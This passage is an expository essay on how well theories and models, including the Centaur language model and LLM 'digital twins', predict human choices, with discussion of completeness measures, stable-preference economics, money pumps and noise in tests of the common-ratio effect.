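### The share of predictable variation that a theory captures

An accuracy of 55 per cent would be remarkable for predicting whether a share price will rise and dreadful for predicting the movement of the Earth. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this contrast to argue that economists should judge a theory against the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information. They call their measure completeness, and published it in a journal in 2022:

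completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of a naive rule − lowest achievable error).

A theory that does no better than the naive rule scores 0, and one that captures all the predictable variation scores 1. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table. For each combination of features, such as the prizes and probabilities in a lottery, the table gives the single prediction that best fits one part of the data. They then test these predictions on another part. This works only if the data contain many observations of each combination.

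Cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight some probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, captured 95 per cent of the predictable variation in the sums that people considered as good as various lotteries. Its predictions were still typically off by about eight units of money (a mean squared error of 67.38), mostly because of variation that the features of the lotteries could not predict, including differences between people. When people made up sequences to look random, their answers were hard to predict, and the best model captured only 24 per cent of what could be predicted from their previous answers.

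A theory's completeness can change when the forecaster has more information, because the lowest achievable error changes. Suppose the theory is that Ben always has tea, and the naive rule is a coin toss. Without information about his sleep, the theory cuts the error from 50 to 30 per cent, the lowest anyone could achieve, so it is fully complete. Once the forecaster records his sleep, the lowest achievable error is 16.7 per cent, and the same theory is only 60 per cent complete. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that low completeness is a reason to look for better theories, and that when completeness is high but errors are still large, there is reason to look for new things to measure.

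A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore proposes reporting completeness alongside restrictiveness, which depends on how badly a theory fits artificial data, according to *Theory as data compression* (2026). Si similarly counted how many random patterns of snack choices each model could match. The usual completeness measure uses whichever version of a theory fits best. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead uses "probabilistic completeness", which averages over all the versions, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand. A theory that could have predicted many different things then gets less credit for having one version that turned out to be right.

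### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Completeness measures how much a theory misses but doesn't identify what it misses. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tried to identify this by collecting choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks on about 9,000 of the pairs to predict what share of people would choose each gamble, then tested the networks on the rest.

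They started with a network that had to obey expected utility theory but could learn any utility function. They then removed restrictions one at a time and measured how often each network picked the gamble that most people had chosen:

| What the network could do | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Learn any utility function for money | 81.41% |
| Also learn how people weight probabilities | 82.33% |
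| Combine the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles in any way | 84.81% |

The last network could value a gamble differently depending on the alternative, which no fixed utility function over gambles allows. But it offered little insight into how people choose. Peterson and colleagues built a simpler model with two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities. Its networks take both gambles as input and set how much each function and each weighting contributes. If one gamble is worse in every outcome, the model gives it a fixed probability of being chosen. This model got 84.15 per cent right, so most of the unrestricted network's benefit came from a few regular effects of context.

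These percentages count pairs of gambles, not people. If 60 per cent of people choose gamble A, a model that predicts 60 per cent is right about the population, but its best guess about a randomly chosen person will be wrong 40 per cent of the time. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their simpler model to individual participants, its average squared error on new decisions was 0.058, only 8 per cent lower than the 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory.

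### Centaur and its critics

In many experiments, a participant makes a long series of choices, and earlier choices help predict later ones. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, a language model that reads a description of the task and a record of what a participant has done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next response. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), they built Centaur by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

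The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* acknowledges that Centaur predicts people's responses better than existing cognitive models do in 159 of 160 experiments. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* puts its accuracy at up to 64 per cent. That figure means little by itself, because the chance of guessing correctly depends on how many responses a task allows.

Centaur beat an estimate of the noise ceiling, which should be impossible. *Centaur* (2024), the preprint, explains that the standard estimate ignores patterns across trials, which Centaur could use. When the researchers made Centaur predict each response separately, it did only about as well as the specialised cognitive models and reached roughly half of the estimated ceiling. A participant's previous responses are new information, like Ben's sleep, and they raise the ceiling.

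Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether the model needs to understand the task. They used the four tasks on which it had performed best, and gave it three kinds of incomplete or misleading input:

- With the instructions removed, Centaur still predicted people's responses better than the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- When new instructions told it always to answer "J", it ignored them and again beat the cognitive models on all four.
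- When it saw only the sequence of responses, with no description of the task at all, it was significantly better on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or switch responses. Xie and Zhu make a similar argument in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. This is a serious objection to the claim that the model simulates human thinking, but it matters much less for prediction, because people do repeat and switch in regular ways, as the rock-paper-scissors players did. Centaur also predicted better with the original instructions than with any of the altered inputs, so it was using more than these cues.

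Other critics argue that a model can predict behaviour accurately without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur offers no mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that two systems can produce the same responses through completely different processes. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's (University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*).

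Larger models may not predict behaviour much better on familiar tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, predicted the choices of new participants in the same experiments equally well when training could adjust more of the model. Larger models kept an advantage on new kinds of experiment. People's own randomness may limit prediction on familiar experiments, but so may the amount of data, and comparing model sizes can't distinguish between the two.

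### Simulating a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to predict the answers of particular people whose lives they knew in some detail. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and opinions. The participants then took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games.

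For each person, a language model received the interview, some of the survey answers or both, and answered questions the researchers had held back. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table compares simulations given both the interview and survey answers with a forecast that ignores who the person is. This forecast is the most common answer for the survey and the sample average for the other two measures.

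| Measure | Same forecast for everyone | Simulation of the person | The person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, share correct | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality, average error on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games, average error on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Dividing the simulations' accuracy of 72.8 per cent by the 79.5 per cent rate at which people repeated their own answers gives a score of 92 per cent for the survey. Always choosing the most common answer scores 75 per cent on the same measure, without using any information about the individual. Completeness is more informative because it measures how much of the possible improvement over that baseline a model achieves. The simulations improved on the baseline by 13.5 percentage points. If people's answers on the two occasions were independent draws from fixed probabilities,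 79.5 per cent agreement would be consistent with a perfect forecaster being right anywhere from 79.5 to about 89 per cent of the time. The figure would be 79.5 per cent if people were certain about some questions and picked evenly between two answers on the others, and close to 89 per cent if they were equally unsure about every question. The simulations therefore achieved between 45 and 67 per cent of the possible improvement.

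Even that range is rough. Some people may remember and repeat their first answers, which raises agreement. Real changes of mind during the two weeks lower agreement, but they don't make the first answers any harder to predict.

The interviews clearly made the simulations more specific to each person. Simulations that had only a person's age, race, politics and similar facts got 60.4 per cent of survey answers right, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. They agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75 per cent of the time and with the actual person only 61 per cent. Simulations that also had the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the actual person 73 per cent. Much of the gain came from a small amount of information, since interview-only simulations got 69.4 per cent right with the full transcript and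 still got 67.1 per cent after the researchers removed four fifths of it. Participants stated the answer to about one scored question in ten during the interview, and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

A smaller language model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions had the best result on the survey, 75.2 per cent. Decision trees, a much older method, reached 72.6 per cent with that kind of training. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same as the decision trees without it.

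None of the personal information helped predict choices in the economic games. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money. People's own later choices were a better guide than the sample average, so whims can't be the whole reason for the failure. The interviews did not capture something lasting about how generous or trusting people are. The models with extra training reduced the error to 0.24 or 0.25, but did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

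### Digital twins in 2025 and 2026

In this field, a digital twin is a language model that is given one person's answers to some questions and used to predict that person's answers to new ones. The most widely used dataset for building them, Twin-2K-500, has more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its standard twins are 71.7 per cent accurate, or about 87.7 per cent of the retest benchmark, and that they reproduce about half of the behavioural effects tested. It adds that such scores do not establish how many human participants twins could replace.

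*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives baselines for interpreting scores like these. Twins given a person's full record had an average accuracy of 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629 because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. The full record improved accuracy only modestly over a twin given no personal information, and not significantly over one given only demographic facts. The twins' average answer also differed significantly from the human average on 105 of 164 outcomes.

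Park and colleagues found a 12-point advantage over demographics on the survey, which seems to contradict this result, but they found no advantage on the games. Personal information seems to help most when the new question resembles the old ones, and Park and colleagues suggest this is why survey answers predict other attitudes well. For example, a twin that predicts someone's view of gun control from his view of taxes may still fail to predict what he will do with ten dollars.

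The same problem appears with personality tests in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), where models were asked to fill in questionnaires as particular people would, based on text those people had written or their scores on the main personality traits. Many of the models gave answers close to the average. This keeps the average error low, since most people are near the middle, but it fails for anyone who is unusually shy or careless. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

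None of these results concerns what someone will do at a particular moment. A twin with the same record every morning will make the same forecast, apart from its own random variation, so at best it can learn Ben's 70 per cent.

### Lives and journeys

Predictions of how children's lives turn out have been far less accurate than predictions of survey answers. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data on thousands of American families to predict six outcomes, including children's school grades at 15 and whether the family had been evicted. The best predictions were only slightly more accurate than a simple benchmark model's (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The choice of method mattered little, as all the methods tended to fail on the same families.

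To predict grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age nine. The best model explained 19 per cent of the variation in grades, so its typical error was only 10 per cent smaller than if it had predicted the average grade for every child. The percentage of correct predictions would have looked much better for some of the other outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6 per cent of families in the training data had been evicted, so predicting "not evicted" every time would have been correct for 94 per cent of them.

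Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. One boy, Charles, had an average grade of 1.75 against a prediction of 3.15. He attended school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother stopped this and his grades recovered. Another child, Bella, lost her father after the last measurement, and her mother became depressed. The models used data that ended at age nine, which could not have included what happened to either child.

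Lundberg and colleagues split prediction error into two parts. Irreducible error is the variation among people whose recorded information is identical, and it sets the noise ceiling. Learning error comes from failing to find the best prediction for such people. More information reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the number of possible combinations soon exceeds the number of people who have ever lived, which makes a lookup table useless. Researchers also cannot estimate the ceiling with a retest, because each person's outcomes at age fifteen occur only once.

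Daily movement is far more predictable. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) analysed three months of phone records from 45,000 people and concluded that an ideal algorithm could predict a typical person's location up to 93 per cent of the time. Northeastern University announced the result under the headline *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010).

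The 93 per cent is an upper limit calculated from entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and not the score of any actual forecast. A typical person's hourly location had an entropy S of 0.8 bits, which is as uncertain as a choice between 2^0.8, or 1.74, equally likely places. For someone who visits N places, the highest possible accuracy Π satisfies

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

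With an entropy S of 0.8 bits and N = 64 places, the maximum predictability Π is about 0.93. Each place was the area around a phone mast, about three square kilometres on average. The researchers also had to extrapolate, because the typical user made no call in about 70 per cent of the hours, leaving no record of where they were.

Later work supports the view that people's locations are highly regular. *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility* found a predictability limit of 88 per cent for 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire, and reports that simple models based on people's past movements came close to it. But most of this accuracy comes from predicting that people will stay where they are. If someone changes location four times a day, a forecaster who always predicts "the same place as an hour ago" will be right for 20 hours out of 24, or 83 per cent, and will miss every journey.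 *From A to B* (2016) distinguishes predicting where someone will be in the next interval from predicting where they will go next, and notes that the limits above 90 per cent apply to the first kind of prediction.

In Song and colleagues' data, a forecaster who names the place where a person is most often found at a given hour of the week is right about 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy rises to about 90 per cent at night, when most people are at home. It is lowest between noon and one o'clock and between six and seven in the evening, when people are going to lunch or leaving work.

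## Whether a more detailed utility function can account for whims

Ben's choice of drink became easier to predict once the forecaster knew how he had slept. A defender of fixed preferences could argue that Ben's tastes may never change, and that a utility function that included his sleep, hunger, past drinks and everything else that matters to him would predict his drink correctly every morning.

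### The case for stable tastes

The classic defence of this view comes from Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, who hold that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". Their argument has four steps:

1. People don't want market goods for their own sake. They want things that they produce from those goods with their own time, skill and knowledge, such as the appreciation of music or social distinction.
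2. Their tastes for these things are stable, and much the same in everyone.
3. The cost of producing them, in money and time, varies from person to person and from year to year. Past consumption affects it, because people learn from some experiences and are dulled by others.
4. When behaviour changes, an economist should therefore look for a change in costs or incomes, and should not stop at "her tastes changed".

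Someone who has listened to a lot of good music needs less time to get the same appreciation from it, so she consumes more appreciation even though her taste for it hasn't changed. With heroin, experience reduces the effect of each dose. Suppose a dose gives a beginner 10 units of euphoria and an experienced user only 5. If a user cuts back from 10 units to 8 as he gains experience, he goes from one dose to 1.6. He uses more heroin and enjoys less euphoria, again with no change of taste.

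Stigler and Becker explain habits by the cost of making decisions. Suppose it costs C to search for the cheapest shop, the best price is p, and the chosen shop's price rises by a fraction δ with each purchase. The best number of purchases between searches is roughly

r = √(2C/(δp)).

If a search takes £2 worth of Marta's time, a packet of coffee costs £4 and the price rises by 1 per cent with each purchase, she should buy ten packets before searching again. Someone watching her might think she stayed with the shop because she liked it and then left on a whim.

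Fads are the closest thing to whims in "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum". Stigler and Becker suggest that people always want social distinction, which they get by adopting a novelty before everyone else, so the goods that provide it keep changing. Fashion should then be strongest in goods that other people can see and that don't last long. For example, it should affect furniture more than houses, and car pistons not at all. Stigler and Becker call these comments tentative and offer no data.

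They also say that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask economists to judge it by its usefulness. The thesis covers behaviour that is widespread or persistent, and one cup of coffee on a Tuesday is neither, so at most it could explain why Marta has coffee on about seven mornings in twenty. To explain which seven, a defender has to extend the thesis to circumstances that change overnight.

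### Hunger, boredom and yesterday's fruit

The simplest extension makes utility depend on a person's state. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 8 to Marta when she is hungry and 4 when she is full, while an apple is worth 6 either way. She takes the chocolate when hungry and the apple when full. Her utility function includes the values for both states, so it stays the same when her choice changes.

Utility can also depend on history. Anna eats either an apple or an orange each day, and prefers the one she didn't eat the day before. Each fruit is worth 10 to her, minus 3 if she had the same one yesterday, so the day after an apple, another apple is worth 7 and an orange 10. A researcher who ignores the order of her choices sees an even split that looks like indifference or random choice, but one who knows what she ate yesterday can predict every choice.

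A liking for variety can produce uneven splits too. Suppose coffee is always worth 3.5 to Marta, and tea is worth 5, minus 1 for each morning in a row she has just had it. If she takes the better drink each morning, she has tea (5), tea again (4) and then coffee, because a third tea would be worth only 3. The cycle then repeats, so she has tea on two thirds of mornings.

This is close to her actual thirteen out of twenty, but her flatmate would have noticed such a regular cycle. Marta could also do better by strictly alternating between tea and coffee, which would give her an average of 4.25 a day instead of 4.17. Economists' models of "rational" habits assume that people look ahead and take this into account.

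Crawford (2010), in *Habits Revealed*, worked out what a household's purchases must look like if its members maximise utility in this forward-looking way, without assuming a particular formula for utility. When he applied this test to real households, allowing for habits made their purchases considerably easier to reconcile with utility maximisation. Demuynck and Verriest (2013), in *I'll never forget my first cigarette*, found a similar result in Spanish cigarette data. A model in which all past smoking matters had more predictive success than one in which only recent smoking matters or than one without habits.

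In *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, however, Dynan (2000) found no evidence that American households' spending on food depended on habits formed in earlier years. Her data were annual, so they cannot rule out boredom that lasts a day.

Even when a utility function fits a person's choices well, it doesn't identify their cause. Anna may choose an orange because she is tired of apples, or because she wants to enjoy tomorrow's apple more. *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (Crawford and Polisson, 2013) proved that models of habit and models of anticipation fit exactly the same finite records of prices, interest rates and purchases, unless the economist assumes more about the form of the utility function.

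### When a theory fits every record

If utility can depend on hunger and on yesterday's fruit, a critic can ask why it should not also depend on the date. Such a utility function could assign 1 to whatever Marta drank on each of her twenty mornings and 0 to the other drink. It would fit her record perfectly, but an equally simple function would have fitted any other record. It does not predict what she will drink on the twenty-first morning.

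Twenty choices between two drinks can produce 1,048,576 different records. The table shows how many of them fit some utility function, assuming there are no ties and Marta takes the drink with the higher utility each morning.

| What the value of a drink may depend on | Compatible records |
|---|---|
| Only which drink it is | 2 |
| Also what she drank the day before | 6 |
| Also what she drank two days before | 26 |
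| The date | 1,048,576 |

The first three theories are informative because almost any record would refute them, while no record could refute the fourth. All 26 records in the third row soon settle into a cycle of four mornings or fewer, so a record with no visible pattern rules out the first three.

Stigler and Becker make the same complaint about their opponents, objecting to the "endless degrees of freedom" that changing tastes provide. "Marta's tastes changed on Tuesday" fits any record as easily as "her circumstances changed on Tuesday". Stigler and Becker explain behaviour only by changes in costs and incomes, because economists already have laws about how people respond to those. Their theory predicts, for example, that a tax will reduce consumption only slightly for a harmful addiction, such as heroin, but substantially for a beneficial one, such as music.

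This restriction is hard to enforce because nobody can directly observe how much skill a person has built up in enjoying music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the functions describing how households turn goods into what they want are very difficult to determine. If an economist infers a hidden state from the choice it is supposed to explain, that state explains the choice no better than the date would.

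In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) proposes a different restriction, which treats two outcomes as distinct only if a rational person may prefer one to the other. Coffee on 3 March and coffee on 4 March then count as the same outcome, so the date alone can't explain a change in choice. But a rational person may surely care whether she gets coffee when she fancies it. If drinking it is the only evidence that she fancied it, the utility function can again fit any record of choices. Its defender needs separate evidence of the whim, such as what Marta says before she reaches the tins, or whether she refuses five pence to switch.

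Defenders of finer descriptions have a good reply to the charge that these are always a dodge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than" and held that we must interpret both as transitive. If we measured three planks on different days and each seemed longer than the next, with the last longer than the first, we would suspect that one had warped before we gave up on the idea of length. It is similarly reasonable to look for a hidden change in Marta, and such searches have sometimes succeeded, as with habits and hunger.

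A critic can answer that people often search for the hidden change and don't find it. The restrictions that would make the theory most informative are the ones that people's choices violate:

- **One ranking for all occasions.** Most of Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants broke this rule.
- **The same choice in the same measured state.** In Heerema and colleagues' data, holding mood constant would barely reduce disagreement between two answers.
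- **Similar tastes in everyone.** Some of Clithero's participants had steady but opposite tastes in snacks, which Stigler and Becker would have to trace to different histories of eating them.
- **No growing desire as a date approaches.** Stigler and Becker doubted that such a shift explained any significant behaviour. But most of the people in Amsterdam who had ordered fruit took an unhealthy snack on the day.

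A weaker restriction, that people choose more money over less whatever their state, fits the evidence better. The students in Zurich almost never broke it, although other experiments found more exceptions. But it doesn't help predict whether Marta will have tea or coffee.

An economist can also leave the states unobserved and assume only that each occurs with a steady frequency. This gives a random utility model, which can be tested by checking whether observed choice frequencies are among those it allows. But it no longer explains any particular whim, which the more detailed utility function was meant to do.

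### Can a dealer exploit someone with whims?

Another argument for consistent preferences is that a dealer could exploit anyone who lacks them, like the stamp collector who pays for a series of trades and ends up with the original stamp. Philosophers call this a money pump.

If the collector sees the whole scheme coming, she can stop after one trade, with a stamp that she prefers to her first. Gustafsson therefore uses a version that works even on someone with foresight. Suppose that Marta, at a single moment, prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. She has a cup of tea, and a dealer tells her in advance that he will make up to three offers:

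1. She can pay a penny to keep her tea, and he will leave.
2. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her tea for coffee.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap her tea for juice.

Marta reasons backwards from the last offer, when she would accept the juice. Refusing the coffee would leave her with juice, and she prefers coffee to juice, so she would accept the coffee. Refusing to pay the penny therefore means ending up with coffee. She prefers tea to coffee by more than a penny, so she pays. She could have kept the tea for nothing by refusing all three offers.

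Marta could escape the money pump by resolving to refuse every offer, but Gustafsson argues that she would have no reason to keep this resolution at the last offer, because she would still prefer juice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this assumes people act as if they had no memory. But Marta could remember her plan and still see no reason to follow it, so the disagreement is about whether making a plan is itself a reason to follow it.

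That disagreement hardly matters for whims, because Gustafsson holds preferences constant throughout the argument. Someone who wants tea today and coffee tomorrow does not have circular preferences on either day.

Suppose Clara has one of two bicycles, A or B, and a shop charges her one cent to swap it for the other. Each day she has a 60 per cent chance of preferring A and a 40 per cent chance of preferring B, independently of other days. She swaps whenever her preference changes from the day before, which happens on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of days. In a year she makes about 175 swaps and pays about $1.75, and she may well end up with the bicycle she started with.

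Clara rode the bicycle she wanted every day. If she had kept A all year, she would have done so on only 60 per cent of days. The swaps gave her 146 more days on the bicycle she wanted, at 1.2 cents each. If riding the right bicycle is worth 10 cents a day to her, she gained $14.60 for her $1.75. Anyone who looked only at the first and last days would miss this gain and conclude that she had paid for nothing.

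The swaps can still be a bad bargain. Suppose the right bicycle is worth only 1.1 cents a day more than the wrong one. Each swap seems worth a cent on the day, but over the year Clara gains $1.61 in value and pays $1.75. She overlooks that whenever she swaps A for B today, she will probably pay to swap back tomorrow.

How often Clara's preference changes also matters. If it changed every minute and the shop made her a hundred offers before she set off, she would pay about 48 cents for a single ride. This money pump works on someone who makes a new error at every decision, at least until she notices, but not on someone whose whims last all day.

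A more realistic way to exploit whims is to sell to people who mispredict them. On a freezing day, Marta was willing to pay £85 for a coat that is worth £70 to her in a typical winter. If she bought it at that price and the seller refused returns, she would be £15 worse off by her usual standards. Gustafsson points out that losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality, but here the seller knows Marta's future taste better than she does, so she loses because of projection bias rather than the whim itself.

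### Wanting to be free to follow a whim

A defender might fit whims such as Clara's swaps into a stable utility function by assigning a value of 10 to any day on which she rides the bicycle she feels like riding, and 0 to any other day. This function stays the same whichever bicycle she fancies, because she consistently wants to follow her whims.

That has consequences an observer can check before any whim arrives, so it is not just another way of fitting every record. On Sunday, Clara should be unwilling to book her bicycles for the week. If swaps were free, she should also pay up to 4 cents a day to keep B available, since she will want it on 40 per cent of days and it is then worth 10 cents more to her than A. Someone who always wanted A would pay nothing for this.

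Clara may also value the freedom to choose in itself. If she only wants to ride the bicycle she fancies, a machine that detected her wish each morning and delivered the right one would be as good as choosing. But if she would pay to choose for herself, she wants something more than the right bicycle. Likewise, a person who has ridden A every day for a year may pay to keep B available, just so that she could take it.

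Gustafsson argues that a person's overall preferences should already include everything she cares about, so a wish to stick to her plans doesn't need a second utility function above the first. By the same reasoning, Clara's wish to be free to follow her whims is one of her ordinary preferences, even though it is a wish about her own wishes, and her utility function should include it.

Other people would rather be rid of their whims. In the online discussion *Against utility functions*, commenters consider a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single, and wants to be single whenever he is in one. One suggests that he might well take a pill to stop the switching, which would show that he doesn't endorse it. Another replies that if the pill left his preferences alone, it would either keep him single forever or tie him to his present partner, and he might refuse both. Or, as the first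 commenter says, he may always want both intimacy and freedom, and notice only the one he lacks. His preferences would then be stable, and he would keep switching because neither option gives him both.

The people in Amsterdam who ordered fruit and then took chocolate may have differed in the same way. Some might have paid to make their order binding, and others to keep the right to change their minds. Both groups would have the same record of ordering fruit and eating chocolate.

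## Working out what people want when their choices vary

Suppose Marta's flatmate also has tea on thirteen mornings out of twenty. Tea is worth five pence more than coffee to Marta and fifty pence more to him, but his choices are ten times noisier. The logit rule depends only on the utility gap relative to the noise, so it predicts a 65 per cent chance of tea for both of them. Nobody could tell from their records which of them cares more about tea.

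Offering a small payment for choosing coffee can distinguish them. With a bonus of five pence, Marta chooses tea half the time, while her flatmate still chooses tea on 64 per cent of mornings. The bonus has to reach fifty pence before he also chooses tea half the time.

A second, harder problem is that the option someone chooses more often may be worth less to them on average. Suppose tea is worth a penny more than coffee to Marta on 13 of 20 mornings, and coffee is worth three pence more on the other seven. She chooses tea more often, but coffee is worth an average of 0.4 pence a day more to her. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time Will Tell* that economists cannot infer preferences from choice frequencies without assuming something about the distribution of the noise. Observing more choices only reduces uncertainty about the frequencies. If Marta has a 65 per cent chance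 of choosing tea each morning, about 29 independent mornings give a 95 per cent chance that she chooses it more often than coffee, but even ten thousand mornings would not show whether the noise is symmetric.

### Noise that looks like a bias

A wrong assumption about noise can make an economist see a bias that isn't there. The best-studied case is the common-ratio effect, a version of a paradox that Maurice Allais described in 1953. It involves two choices:

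- £16 for certain, or an 80 per cent chance of £21;
- a 25 per cent chance of £16, or a 20 per cent chance of £21.

The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four. Under expected utility theory, this divides both options' expected utilities by four, so anyone who takes the £16 in the first choice should take the safer option in the second, but many people switch. In a similar pair of questions that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80 per cent took the certain sum, but 65 per cent took the riskier option when both chances were reduced. The usual explanation is that people give certainty extra weight.

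Noise alone can produce some of this. Suppose Marta's utility is the square root of the money. The certain £16 then has a utility of 4 and the gamble 3.67, a gap of 0.33. In the second choice the utilities are 1 and 0.92, a gap of only 0.08. If her noise scale is one third in both choices, she takes the safer option 73 per cent of the time in the first and 56 per cent in the second. She will switch from safe to risky in 32 per cent of pairs of answers and from risky to safe in only 15 per cent. She therefore appears to overvalue certainty, even though her underlying preferences are fully consistent with expected utility theory.

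This result depends on which part of Marta's choice is random. If she instead drew a new utility function for money on each occasion, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, dividing the chances by four would not change how often she chose each option. A fall from 73 to 56 per cent would then refute expected utility theory.

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) therefore recommend a stricter test, which counts a common-ratio effect only if the majority choice changes. Under this test, Marta still counts as an expected utility maximiser, because 56 per cent is more than half. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that the test gives no false alarms under many models of noise, provided, roughly, that errors are as likely to favour one option as the other.

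In *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023), Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues re-examined 143 experimental designs and found the standard effect in 59 per cent of them, no effect in 30 per cent and the reverse in the rest. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their stricter majority test to the same designs and found the effect in 41 per cent and the reverse in 7 per cent.

Most of these are group data, and a group can fail the majority test even if every member's preferences satisfy expected utility. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both choices and the rest prefer the riskier one. If those who prefer the safer option always choose it when the £16 is certain, but choose it only half the time in the second choice, the safe share falls from 67 to 33 per cent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that an economist who allows for such lopsided noise will almost never detect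 a real effect. They simulated choices by people who do overweight certainty. The majority test rejected expected utility in 9,727 of 10,000 simulations, and the more forgiving criterion did so in three. This is a good reason not to use the forgiving criterion as a test, but it doesn't show that the noise in people's choices is never lopsided.

### Asking for a price

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations instead of choices. In the example above, Marta would fill in two blanks:

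1. £__ for certain is as good as an 80 per cent chance of £21.
2. A 25 per cent chance of £__ is as good as a 20 per cent chance of £21.

Under expected utility, both answers are £13.44. Someone who gives certainty extra weight needs less money in the first blank than in the second. McGranaghan and colleagues asked 900 people online questions of this kind and found no systematic difference between the two answers.

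Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that noise can distort valuations too. Suppose Marta misjudges the utility of each gamble by 0.5, upwards or downwards with equal probability. Her first answer is then £10.02 or £17.36, which averages £13.69. The same error matters four times as much in the second question, where the chances are a quarter of the size. Her answer there is £2.78 or £32.10, which averages £17.44. Anyone comparing the averages would find a common-ratio effect that doesn't exist. If she made larger errors in the first question, the comparison could instead hide a real effect. Counting how often each answer is higher avoids this problem, but fails if the two errors are related in certain ways.

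The amounts on offer also help explain why the studies disagree. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what a person with a moderate bias towards certainty would do in 3,645 pairs of choices with different amounts and chances. This person would switch in only 383 of them, all with a guaranteed sum between 0.8 and 1.2 times the gamble's average payout. Earlier researchers mostly chose amounts close to this range. McGranaghan and colleagues tested a wider range, and in their experiments the majority test shows the effect 10 per cent of the time and its reverse equally often. The common-ratio effect may therefore be real but limited to choices between options of similar value.

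Since Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's work in 1971, researchers have found that people often choose a likely moderate prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. This disagreement between choices and valuations is an old argument against stable preferences, but it can also occur when preferences are stable, if one method of measuring them is noisier than the other. A person who prefers the safer bet might choose it 90 per cent of the time and price it higher only 60 per cent of the time.

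In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations of results stable but noisy preferences could produce. They then examined 747 earlier experiments, most of which had seemed to show that people are more cautious when choosing than when pricing. Between 80 and 90 per cent were consistent with stable preferences.

That test is weak because half of all possible combinations count as consistent even under their strongest assumptions. For 424 of the experiments, they could also compare each person's choices with the same person's valuations. Using these comparisons, and assuming that tastes and errors follow bell curves, they rejected stability in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious than valuations in roughly half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. Unless the bell-curve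 assumption is wrong, people seem to want slightly different things depending on how they are asked, but these results don't support the familiar claim that choosing makes them more cautious.

### How long a choice takes

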